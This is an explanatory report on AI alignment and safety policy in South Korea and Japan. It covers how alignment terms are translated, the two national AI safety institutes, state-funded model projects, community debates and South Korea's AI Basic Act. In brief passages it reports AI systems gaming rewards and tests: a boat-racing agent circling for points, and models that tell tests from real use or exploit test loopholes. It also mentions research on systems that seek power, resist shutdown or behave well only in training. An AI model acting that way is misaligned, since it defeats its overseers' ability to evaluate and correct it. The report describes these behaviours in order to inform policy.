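# AI alignment and AI safety policy in South Korea and Japan

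## What do "alignment" and "AI safety" mean, and where do the two countries stand in AI?

South Korea and Japan each have a national law on artificial intelligence, a government institute for AI safety and a small community of researchers who work on AI alignment. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, provides for fines, while Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no penalties. The two institutes, K-AISI in South Korea and J-AISI in Japan, opened in 2024. Most of the ideas behind these laws and institutes were first developed in English by American and British researchers, companies and officials. Koreans and Japanese have since translated these ideas and changed some of them.

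### Alignment, and the wider idea of safety

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when the system is capable enough to act against them unnoticed. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at the American company OpenAI, described a small failure of alignment. OpenAI had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players try to finish the course ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the way, and OpenAI rewarded the program only for points. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It drove in circles there, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. It scored about 20 percent higher than human players.

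The program did what its training rewarded, but the reward was a poor stand-in for what its makers wanted. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this goal misspecification. It also describes goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that fits its training data but wrongly applies it in new situations. The report surveys the research for governments, and both South Korea and Japan have nominees on its advisory panel.

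Anyone watching the boat can see that something has gone wrong, but it is less certain that people would notice a failure in a more capable system. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and more often exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Their definition of alignment also leaves open whose intentions count: a developer's, a user's, a community's or a whole society's. A model that satisfies its American developer may still break a norm that Korean or Japanese users take for granted.

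AI safety is broader than alignment. In English-language research it mainly means preventing severe harm from AI, and misalignment is only one source of such harm. A model that helps a criminal write malicious software is doing what its user intends, but it is not safe. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of human control) and wider effects on society, such as job losses. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise has separate chapters on risk assessment, building trustworthy systems and control.

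The scope of "safety" is less settled. The international report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage in its 2025 edition, but dropped them in 2026 to concentrate on risks from the most capable models. The South Korean and Japanese governments still use the term broadly, to include privacy, fairness, security and transparency. J-AISI (2026), in slides dated 1 July, lists its scope as social impact, governance, AI systems, content and data. "AI safety" in a Korean or Japanese document therefore does not necessarily refer to catastrophe or loss of control.

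### Frontier models, computing power and tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University, commenting on South Korea's plans to build one, told the *Korea Times* that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

Lawmakers who want a fixed threshold often use training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). South Korea's law sets its threshold for the largest systems at 10²⁶ FLOPs. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, and 10,000 such chips working together would take 116 days. Training compute is convenient for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is a rough guide to what a model can do, partly because it excludes the computing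 power a model uses while it answers. Bengio and colleagues note that much recent progress comes from letting models use more computing power at that stage and from refinement after the initial training.

Testing a model is the more direct way to learn what it can do. An evaluation is a systematic assessment of a model's performance, abilities, weaknesses or likely effects, before or after release. Safety evaluations test for particular dangers, such as a model's ability to help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, for instance by rewording a forbidden request to try to get it past the model's safeguards.

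Test scores can mislead for the same reason the boat's score did. In August 2026, during a South Korean state contest to build a national AI model, critics raised the possibility of "benchmaxing", which means tuning a model to the published form of a test. An index run by the firm Artificial Analysis supplied 25 of the 100 points in that round. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026) reports that the science ministry asked the firm to check, and that the firm replied it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting. The ministry left the matter out of the scoring. The firm's answer clears the contestants of the crudest form of benchmaxing, but it cannot establish that a high score will carry over to ordinary work.

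### The safety institute as a type of body

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States announced its own institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counts Japan's institute, founded in February 2024, as the third in the first wave.

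Their account contains much of the reason the model spread, though they do not set out to explain it. Testing for dangerous abilities had taken off only in late 2022 and early 2023, inside companies and a few nonprofits, and the nonprofits could not keep pace with the industry. Governments wanted technical staff of their own. Japan and South Korea both signed the Bletchley declaration, which described the worry in terms taken from alignment research, as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

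First-wave institutes are technical government bodies whose mandate is limited to the safety of advanced AI, and they have no regulatory powers. Their work centres on evaluations. Institutes that fit this description can still differ considerably, and newspapers tend to conflate three separate jobs.

By May 2024 the British institute had tested whether models could assist cyberattacks, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, or act on their own in ways that people would struggle to control, and whether users could bypass the models' safeguards. It needed the developers' cooperation to get access, and Araujo and colleagues think its government status probably helped, since a company that refused could expect tougher rules later.

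Guidance describes how companies can do their own testing and leaves the decision to them. J-AISI has published guides to evaluation and red teaming. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues placed J-AISI downstream of the British and American institutes, because it planned to adopt evaluations developed elsewhere and had announced it would do no research and development itself.

A regulator can order a company to act and punish it for refusing. The European Union's AI Office both tests AI systems and enforces the EU's AI Act, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*. South Korea splits these jobs between K-AISI, which is a research body, and a ministry, which can issue corrective orders and fines.

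Critics quoted by Araujo and colleagues complain that the institutes duplicate existing standards bodies, neglect issues such as fairness or competitiveness, and are too close to the companies they test. Governments kept founding them anyway. More than twenty countries affirmed the institutes' role at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to Mohanty and Bharadwaj's *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) dates the first meeting of an international network of institutes, in San Francisco, to 21 and 22 November 2024. South Korea and Japan both belong to the network. Britain's institute and the network have since dropped "safety" from their names. The institute is now the AI Security Institute, and by July 2026 the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

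### South Korea and Japan in late 2026

Neither country has a company at the frontier. Both governments are paying to get closer to it, by different routes.

In June 2025, South Korea began a contest among its AI developers to build a model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, as Nam (2026) reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. Two of the five original teams were eliminated in January 2026. Motif Technologies, a startup, took a vacant place but was eliminated on 18 August, which left LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. Motif's model had just ranked tenth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest place for any country other than the United States and China. The ministry marked it down for usability, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next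 cut*. At the briefing on Motif's elimination, the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, called South Korea one of the world's three leading AI powers, a claim for which Motif's model was the best evidence on that index.

The target is now out of reach. Officials admit that competition changed after the American company Anthropic previewed its model Claude Mythos in April 2026. The contest will continue, with two finalists due in February 2027, but *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) describes a second programme that will start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money. The government sees the leading Chinese open-source models as its rivals. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that about 3.9 trillion won of the total would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors and the rest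 would buy training data. A cluster of that size could train a model past the Korean law's 10²⁶ threshold within months.

Japan has concentrated its funding on a single consortium and on AI for robots. The consortium, Noetra, is a company led by SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. It has 44 investors and began full-scale work in July 2026. The state will give it up to 1 trillion yen ($6.2 billion) over five years, according to Chen's *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (2026). Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026) reports that the first instalment, 387.3 billion yen, is for a foundation model for AI that controls robots. Noetra plans to develop a reasoning model in phases from the current fiscal year, a model that handles text, images, video and sound by fiscal 2028, and one that understands physical space around fiscal 2030, according to NEC's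 *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026).

Each country is building on an industry it already has. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make most of the specialised memory that AI processors need, while Japan is among the largest makers of industrial robots. Both countries depend on the United States for the processors. Noetra, for example, plans to install about 27,500 Nvidia chips and begin operations in June 2028. "Sovereign AI", meaning models and computing that a country can run without depending on a foreign company or government, is therefore more an aim than a reality in both countries. Investment is another tie to the United States. Xinhua's *SoftBank's CEO outlines 4 pillars to drive AI expansion* reported in June 2026 that SoftBank is also putting money into OpenAI.

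Ageing populations give both governments a reason to put AI to work quickly. People aged 65 or over made up 29.4 percent of Japan's population in September 2025, and South Korea passed 20 percent in December 2024. The Japanese government wants 10 million AI-equipped robots in more than a dozen sectors by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」* (2026) describes such robots as Japan's core answer to its low birth rate and labour shortage. Officials in both countries therefore weigh safety measures against the visible drawbacks of slowing adoption.

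A few public bodies do most of the AI policy work. In South Korea, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) both promotes the AI industry and regulates it, since it runs the model contest and implements the AI Basic Act. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes the ministry's approach as "minimum regulation", and MSIT is generally deferring fines for at least a year. K-AISI is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state laboratory.

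In Japan, the Cabinet Office leads the council of twelve ministries and agencies that reviews government policy for J-AISI. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) funds Noetra and, with the Digital Agency, oversees IPA, which houses J-AISI's secretariat. IPA changed its English name in 2026 from Information-technology Promotion Agency to Innovation Platform Agency, but the old name is still in use, for example in an OECD entry of 30 July, *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026).

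### Timeline

- May 2023: The G7 countries, under Japan's presidency, agree to start the Hiroshima AI Process.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the Bletchley summit; Britain and the United States announce safety institutes.
- February 2024: Japan opens J-AISI.
- May 2024: South Korea co-hosts the AI Seoul Summit.
- November 2024: South Korea opens K-AISI; the international network of institutes first meets.
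- June 2025: Japan promulgates the AI Promotion Act.
- June 2025: South Korea launches its national model contest.
- 22 January 2026: South Korea's AI Basic Act takes effect.
- July 2026: Noetra begins full-scale development in Japan with state funding.
- October 2026: South Korea sets out its 4.7 trillion won frontier programme for 2027.

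## How are alignment terms and writings carried into Japanese and Korean?

Japanese and Korean writers can either spell a foreign technical term phonetically or translate it. Japanese writers mostly spell "alignment" phonetically, while Korean writers mostly translate it. Phonetic spellings use the katakana script in Japanese and the ordinary alphabet, hangul, in Korean. Translators in both languages usually use a compound of Chinese origin. Readers who know the English term can recognize it from a phonetic spelling, but newcomers can't tell what it means. A translation gives newcomers some idea of the meaning, but it also brings to mind the word's other meanings.

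| English | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| alignment | アライメント or アラインメント (phonetic); 整合 "consistency"; 調整 "adjustment" | 정렬 "lining up"; 얼라인먼트 (phonetic) |
| misalignment | ミスアライメント (phonetic); 不整合 "inconsistency" | 오정렬 "faulty lining up"; 정렬 실패 "alignment failure" |
| safety | セーフティ (phonetic); 安全性 "safeness" | 안전 |
| security | セキュリティ (phonetic) for computers; 安全保障 for nations | 보안 for computers; 안보 for nations |
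| existential risk | 存亡リスク "survival-or-ruin risk"; 実存的リスク "existential risk" | 실존적 위험 "existential risk" |

### Alignment and misalignment

Japanese writers do not agree even on the phonetic spelling of "alignment". The pseudonymous blogger bioshok3 (2024), in *AIのもたらす深刻なリスクとその歴史的背景* ("The serious risks AI brings and their historical background"), found two spellings in use and thought アライメント was probably more common among people who write about threats to human survival. One possible translation, 整合, has a practical advantage because adding the negative prefix 不 gives 不整合, a ready-made word for misalignment. Someone had also proposed a four-character phrase, 馴致善道, in which 馴致 ("taming") stands for alignment and 善道 ("the good path") for governance.

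"Taming" brings back the idea of control, which English writers had moved away from. According to bioshok3, Rob Bensinger suggested "AI alignment" to the American researcher Paul Christiano in 2017 as a replacement for "the control problem". A commenter on Language Log's *Alignment* instead remembers it replacing "friendly AI", a phrase that had confused people. In both accounts, "alignment" replaced an earlier term, and it is vague enough that a translator has to decide how much to spell out.

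The sentence "AI alignment is an unsolved problem" can go into Japanese like this:

- AIアライメントは未解決の問題である。 ("AI alignment is an unsolved problem.")
- AIの目標と人間の意図との整合は未解決の問題である。 ("Consistency between an AI's goals and human intentions is an unsolved problem.")

The first version keeps the technical term, but a reader may know アライメント only as wheel alignment. The second is easy to follow, but its translator had to choose what should be consistent with what, which researchers dispute. That choice more or less sides with Christiano, whose narrow 2018 definition calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. bioshok3 reports that some object to this definition because it leaves out the ethical question of which values an AI ought to have.

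*The ABCs of AI Alignment* (2025), a beginner's guide on the Japanese developers' site Zenn, opens with a rabbit who complains that "alignment" sounds like a difficult word. The word's unfamiliarity can be useful to a specialist. In *AI Alignment as Legal Science*, Okamoto, who works at a law firm, can coin 法的アライメント ("legal alignment") without displacing an older Japanese term. Okamoto argues that science and engineering cannot settle questions of value on their own, and that Japanese legal scholars should take up alignment as a branch of their subject.

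The Korean translation of "alignment", 정렬, is the ordinary word for lining things up. Programmers also use it for sorting, so a 정렬 알고리즘 is a sorting algorithm. The phonetic 얼라인먼트 avoids that confusion, but 정렬 is shorter and combines easily with other words. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence Ethics Based Alignment Technology* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses 오정렬 for misalignment, 외부 정렬 for outer alignment and 내부 정렬 for inner alignment. Outer alignment means giving a system a goal that matches human values, which failed in the case of the boat that circled a lagoon for points. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue the goal it was given.

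Kim and colleagues, who work at ETRI, K-AISI's parent laboratory, present alignment as one technical method for making AI ethical. Their examples of failures include Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew within 24 hours in 2016 after it posted racist messages, and the Korean chatbot Iruda, which launched in December 2020 and lasted less than a month amid complaints about hate speech and privacy. They also describe a health model that rated Black patients as lower-risk because less money had been spent on their care, a case many English-speaking researchers would classify as bias rather than alignment.

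This breadth does not seem to come from the Korean word, since Kim and colleagues take their ethical framework partly from IBM, an American company. They also cover systems that seek power, resist shutdown or behave well only during training, so the Korean term still includes the catastrophic sense of alignment.

### Safety, security and peace of mind

A single Japanese news story can contain three versions of "AI safety". In October 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026) reported on the first joint technical workshop of the Japanese and Korean institutes. The article writes the institutes' name phonetically, as AIセーフティ・インスティテュート, but calls their subject AIの安全性, and the headline uses the plainer AI安全機関 ("AI safety bodies"). The phonetic name makes J-AISI recognisable as a counterpart of the British and American institutes, but it is less helpful to Japanese readers who want to know what the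 institute does.

Translation back into English can also obscure a term's meaning. J-AISI gives its purpose in English as "safe, secure, and reliable AI". An English reader will probably take "secure" to mean protected against hackers, but the Japanese word behind it is 安心, which means peace of mind and often appears beside 安全 ("safety") as a set phrase.

Korean uses 보안 for computer and information security and 안보 for national security, while English can use "security" for both. K-AISI's *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간* (2026), a notice about its quarterly forecasts, includes a scenario called 안보 우선 AI 안전, or "AI safety with national security first". An English translator has to add "national" to keep the meaning clear. Anyone translating the new name of Britain's AI Security Institute into Korean has to decide which kind of security the British meant. K-AISI's staff have avoided the choice in at least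 one notice by writing 영국 AISI, "the UK AISI".

안전 is an everyday word, and K-AISI's director, Kim Myuhng-ju, uses it in an everyday way. In the interview *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026), he warned that AI can harm people who have never used it and called for safety measures that the public can feel. Korean journalists spell some testing terms phonetically. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (정, 2026), part of a newspaper series on AI "safeguards" (세이프가드), translates "safety" and "reliability" but writes "red teaming" as 레드티밍, so readers can understand the purpose of the tests more easily than the method.

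### Existential risk

bioshok3 translates "existential risk" as 存亡リスク, where 存亡 means survival or ruin. The essay uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. A permanent dictatorship would therefore count even if nobody died. 存亡 conveys how serious the risk is, but readers who see only the word may think of extinction alone. The alternatives, 実存的リスク in Japanese and 실존적 위험 in Korean, are closer to the English, but they share a root with each language's word for existentialism and can suggest a crisis of meaning.

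When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026, the Korean outlet AI Post ran 유진's *미 정부 AI 안전 수장, 오픈AI 이사회 합류…"정렬 없는 초지능은 인류 멸망"* (2026). The last part means "superintelligence without alignment is the extinction of humanity". The outlet expected readers to understand 정렬 ("alignment") in a headline without an explanation. The headline leaves out the "could" and "most" in the quotation under it, which says that without stronger safeguards, people could permanently lose control and most of them could die.

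### The Korean edition of the international report

K-AISI is better placed than any blogger or journalist to standardize Korean AI safety terms. On 4 March 2026 it released an official Korean edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. According to Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026), its own experts translated the report, focusing on quality and consistent terminology, to help Korean readers better understand AI safety.

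Member organisations of the AI Safety Consortium, a body attached to K-AISI, also supplied examples of Korean law, institutions and technology for the Korean version. These examples make the report more useful to Korean officials, who might otherwise think it describes other countries' problems, but readers who want to know what the international report said have to distinguish its text from the Korean additions.

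The first official Korean edition translates the 2025 report, even though the 2026 report was already out when it appeared. It therefore includes material on bias, privacy and copyright that the international authors dropped from the 2026 report. This makes it a better fit for the broad Korean use of "safety" than its successor will be.

That successor was in preparation by May. At an event in Seoul on 15 May, Kim Myuhng-ju said that the institute had matched 26 Korean cases to the framework of the 2026 report, according to KDI's *'2026 International AI Safety Report' Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026). KDI, a state think tank, helped organise the event. The cases cover technical safeguards, companies' risk management, misuse and the reduction of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as true). Loss of control is not among the listed topics, though the list may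 be incomplete.

It is hard to judge how many people have read the Korean edition. K-AISI's website shows about 1,600 views of the notice, but that is a poor proxy for how many people read a long report.

### Books, courses and essays

The best-known English books reached both countries at about the same time. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) came out in Japanese and Korean in 2017, and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) in both languages in 2021. Russell's English subtitle refers to "the problem of control", his main subject. The Japanese edition, *AI新生*, has a subtitle about making "human-compatible intelligence", which stays close to the English title. The Korean title asks how to make AI that coexists with humans (공존) and does not mention control.

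Even with these books in print, bioshok3 wrote in January 2024 that almost nothing in Japanese covered the background, reasoning and remedies together. The essay, more than 140 pages long, was an attempt to fill the gap. It runs from the transhumanists of the 1990s to proposals for controlling the supply of computing power.

Some of the best parts of bioshok3's essay are its translations. It glosses "specification gaming", the fault of the boat that chased points, as 単純な点数主義, roughly "simple-minded points-chasing". For an AI that hides its intentions, it uses 猫を被る, literally "to put on a cat", an idiom for feigning meekness. The essay links mostly to English pages, many of them on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of the argument about alignment has taken place. Japanese readers therefore need English to check its case for worry.

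The ten-page survey by Kim and colleagues serves a similar purpose for Korean engineers, and nearly all of its 42 references are also in English.

Organised study also relies on English. AI Safety Tokyo, which also writes its name as AI Safety 東京, runs a reading group in English. There is little evidence of courses taught in Japanese or Korean.

Machine translation has made the English material easier to reach, but the quality is uneven. In March 2026 an automated feed published a Japanese version of *AI Alignment, Catastrophic Risk, and Why Governments Are Finally Paying Attention* (2026). It translated "alignment" as 対列, a word that Japanese writers on the subject do not use, and turned the paperclips in a famous thought experiment into "paper clamps". A stronger model would have done better, but a newcomer has no way to tell which term is standard.

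In 2023, two members of AI Safety Tokyo raised objections that better translation software would not address. They were responding to a LessWrong post of machine-translated introductions to AI safety, titled *The best AI safety introductions for Japanese speakers*. One member replied that Japanese readers already had unlimited machine translation in their browsers, and that doing it for them showed how little effort the sender was willing to make. The same member thought human translation might help. The other said that nobody was trying to explain why British and American views of AI mattered in Japan.

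### Where people discuss the subject

Japanese discussion is scattered across personal accounts and notebooks. bioshok3 posts on X, and the rabbit appears on Zenn. Other writers use note, a general blogging site, or Scrapbox, a service for linked notes. Much of what they write is about using AI and only touches on safety. For example, in study-group notes from the first months of GPT-4, nishio observed that Japanese speakers got less than English speakers from the same system at the same price, and expected the gap to grow. No dated readership figures are available for any of this writing, and a long essay shows only its author's commitment to the subject.

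In South Korea the most visible forum is 특이점이 온다 ("The singularity is coming"), a board on DC Inside, a large and mostly anonymous discussion site. The board shares its name with the Korean edition of Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. That book is mainly about accelerating progress, so the board's users may have gathered more out of excitement about AI than fear of it, though this is inferred only from the name. There is no dated count of the board's posts on alignment or of Korean users on LessWrong.

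LessWrong had little information on Japan, at least in 2023. ChristianKl (2023) posted the question *What's the state of AI safety in Japan?* in May, and one person answered. The answer mentioned little beyond a conference held in March and some recorded talks.

### The argument over how to persuade Japan

A longer discussion had begun on 11 March 2023, the first day of that conference. Kadoi, a Japanese user of LessWrong, asked in both languages *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan?*

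Some who replied doubted it was worth the effort. One had heard of little progress towards powerful AI in Japan and asked whether the country needed special attention. Another thought Japanese academics might be less "allergic" to alignment than Western ones and that, if so, Americans might later re-import the idea, since people are more willing to hear strange things from another culture.

The most developed answer came from a New York lawyer who had lived in Tokyo for twelve years, evidently Harold Godsoe, whom AI Safety 東京 lists as a member. Godsoe had a "hunch" that abstract arguments for AI safety would never catch on in Japan. In this account, an abstract argument starts from standard premises about AI, concludes that there is a small probability of one very specific disaster, and infers that people must act now to prevent it. Many listeners cannot follow that last step. An argument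 from context uses the same premises to conclude that social disruption is highly probable, so people must urgently gather information. Godsoe thought that most Japanese, and perhaps most people anywhere, would easily accept the argument from context.

ColinRowat, an economist in Tokyo, agreed for different reasons. Rowat had met nobody over the conference weekend who had built or run a system that lives depended on, such as an aircraft or a nuclear plant, and many of the conversations had felt like an intellectual game. Rowat expected, "perhaps naively", that grounded arguments would do well in Japan because it is famously averse to risk. Godsoe replied that they were saying the same thing, and that turning abstract talk into realistic scenarios was part of daily legal work.

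Godsoe admitted that the claim needed much more support. The evidence Godsoe gave was that the European Union was writing specific laws against "abstract" problems such as bias and biometrics, while Japan was trying to govern AI flexibly as the technology changed. This evidence is weak because bias and biometric surveillance are among the most concrete AI risks, and governments have many reasons besides a national style of reasoning to avoid strict laws.

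The argument also has an internal difficulty, because Godsoe's two versions differ in more than presentation. One ends in prevention and the other in finding out more. Godsoe expected them to lead to similar actions if the case for existential risk is sound, and they might if the information arrives in time. But a government could accept the second version in full, set up a body to study AI, and never consider whether to stop anything.

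Another commenter in the thread, who used ChatGPT to translate the reply into Japanese, recommended that Japanese scientists introduce the subject to their colleagues. The commenter noted that people in Britain and the United States still disagreed about whether to publicise it widely, because some feared it would speed up an AI race. A third commenter thought newspaper coverage was already making the abstract risks concrete. If so, the choice between the two styles would matter less each year.

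Kadoi commented on the thread again nearly a year and a half after asking the question. By then, several Japanese organisations had formed, and researchers were discussing alignment, including extinction, mainly in Japanese on one organisation's Slack channel. Kadoi felt that many people in Japan were asking how humanity and highly capable AI could live and prosper together, and personally traced this question to the country's animist and polytheist background. Neither Godsoe nor Rowat had proposed that framing. Kadoi, who does not speak fluent English, translated the comment into English with DeepL.

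## What does South Korea's AI Basic Act require, and does it bind frontier developers?

The AI Basic Act applies to the companies that train the largest AI models, including foreign companies whose models affect users in South Korea, but it constrains them only weakly. Developers judge for themselves whether a model falls under the safety duties, there is no public record of MSIT finding that any model does, and the largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000).

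The Act has 46 articles (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). Only six of them, Articles 31 to 36, impose obligations on businesses, while 17 promote AI technology and industry.

### From bill to law

MSIT set out to write an AI law in December 2019, and getting one took five years. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes that process from the perspective of an insider and critic. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, advised MSIT in 2021 against copying the EU's approach and later helped shape the government's list of fixes to the Act.

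An earlier bill contained the principle that the state should allow AI first and regulate it later. Civic groups objected, the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the principle, and the bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in 2024. The next National Assembly merged nineteen bills into one, dropped the principle and renamed "high-risk" AI "high-impact" AI, a term borrowed from a Canadian bill. Members knew the text was unfinished, and on 17 December 2024 the chair of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee proposed passing it first and repairing it later. The Assembly passed it on 26 December.

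The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, which left companies a year to prepare, but they spent much of it waiting for details. MSIT released draft rules in September and took comments on the draft Enforcement Decree from 12 November to 22 December. The final decree came out on 21 January 2026, one day before the Act took effect. Hwang Jeonga, one of the few former scientists on the Assembly's science committee, had proposed a three-year delay, but the committee did not support it.

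The Act states most duties in a sentence or two. The decree sets thresholds and exceptions, ministerial notices add procedures, and five guidelines give methods and examples. Much of the practical detail is in the guidelines, which do not bind the courts.

### Developers, operators and users

The Act regulates two kinds of "AI business operators": developers, which develop AI and provide it to others, and AI-using operators, which provide products or services that use a developer's AI. A company can be both.

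MSIT reads the term "AI-using operator" more narrowly than its English translation may suggest. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a Korean law firm's guide, translates it as "AI deployer", which readers who know the EU's AI Act may take to mean any organisation that uses an AI system. Park illustrates the difference with a company that develops hiring software, a startup that resells it, an employer that uses it, and a person who applies for a job. The employer is a deployer under the EU's law and has duties, and the law protects the applicant. Under MSIT's guidelines, the developer and the reseller have duties, and the employer is a "user" whom they must protect. The applicant is an "affected person", and of the duties on high-impact AI, only the impact assessment is meant for affected people.

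MSIT chose this reading to spare ordinary businesses from regulation without amending the Act. Park thinks that the phrase "AI-using" fits the employer better than the reseller, and that a court could reject the ministry's view. Lawyers also disagree about what the guidelines mean. Eichen, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, counts a company that serves the public with off-the-shelf AI as an AI-using operator, and excludes only internal uses such as experiments and tests. A hospital that uses purchased AI to help treat patients is a user in Park's account of the guidelines, but could be an operator in Eichen's.

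An operator also becomes a developer, with a developer's duties, if it fundamentally changes the AI it has bought or builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system.

The Act applies to foreign companies whose activities abroad affect the South Korean market or users in South Korea. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* notes that this may reach further than the EU's law, since a company doesn't have to have put its system on the Korean market to be covered. The Act exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence or security.

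A foreign operator with no address or office in South Korea must also appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in the previous year.
- It earned at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) from AI services in the previous year.
- It averaged at least 1 million users a day in South Korea during the last three months of the previous year.
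- MSIT has fined it for disobeying a corrective or suspension order.

The representative submits safety documents to MSIT and helps the company meet its duties on high-impact AI. Any large American developer would meet the revenue condition, but one with a Korean office does not need a representative.

### Labels for generative AI

Article 31 affects the most companies. Anyone who offers a product or service that uses generative or high-impact AI must tell users so in advance. A line in the terms of service, on the packaging or on the screen is enough. Providers of generative AI must also label what it produces. If the output stays inside the service, as in a chatbot conversation, a logo or notice in the interface is enough. If users can download or share the output, the file itself must carry the label, either in a form people can see or hear, or as a machine-readable mark with at least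 one notice to the user.

The rules are stricter for deepfakes, meaning sounds, images or video that people could mistake for real ones. These need a label that people can recognise, and Eichen reports that a video must show a logo throughout any AI-generated clip. Artists may use a less intrusive notice. The duties do not apply where the use of AI is already obvious, or where a company uses the AI only for internal work.

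Ordinary users make most deepfakes, and the Act does not regulate them. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, gives the example of Grok, a model from the American company xAI, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. The Act would require a label on such an image but offers nothing to the person in it. A separate law on sexual violence makes it a crime to create such images for distribution.

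Park blames a drafting error for the nearly identical labelling duties in the article's second and third paragraphs. Park also notes that eleven of the committee's twenty members were former journalists, while only three had a background in science or technology.

### High-impact AI

Articles 33 to 35 cover AI that may seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights and that operates in a listed field. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation, gives ten fields: energy, drinking water, health services, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, decisions about individuals such as hiring and lending, transport, public bodies' decisions on matters such as eligibility for services, and assessment of school pupils. The government can add others by decree.

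Under Article 33, an operator must check before launch whether its system qualifies as high-impact AI, and can ask MSIT to confirm the answer. Under the guidelines, a system qualifies only if it is used in a listed field and is capable of serious effects. The second condition often depends on human review. A system usually falls outside the category if a person with real authority examines its output and makes the final decision, but it may qualify if that person merely approves what the software recommends.

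Fully automated hiring meets this test, but software that ranks applicants for a manager who then decides generally does not. MSIT has said that few current uses qualify apart from self-driving vehicles at Level 4 or above, which can drive without human help in set conditions, and that the rules are aimed at future risks. The decree also excuses self-driving cars, nuclear facilities, digital medical products and self-navigating ships from some or all of the duties if they comply with their own sector's laws.

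Article 34 gives the operators of whatever remains five main duties:

- They must run a risk management plan.
- They must explain the system's results, its main criteria and its training data, as far as is technically feasible.
- They must protect users.
- They must put people in charge of supervising the system.
- They must keep records of these measures, for five years under the decree.

Developers and AI-using operators share this work. For instance, a developer builds in error detection and an emergency stop, while the operator must remain able to pause or disable the system. Operators must publish the main points of their plans and the name of a responsible person.

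Under Article 35, operators should "endeavour" to assess the effects of high-impact AI on basic rights. They face no penalty for failing to do so, but public bodies must give priority to assessed products, which improves an operator's chances of selling to the state.

### Which models count as high-performance AI?

Article 32 is the part of the Act written for frontier models. Park traces it to the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and partly to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The 10²⁶ threshold comes from the decree, because the Act leaves the figure to the government.

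For a conventional language model, engineers estimate training compute with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

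Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold of 10²⁶. Training it on 50 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the threshold. The model reaches the threshold at about 41.7 trillion tokens, but its abilities don't change in any particular way at that point.

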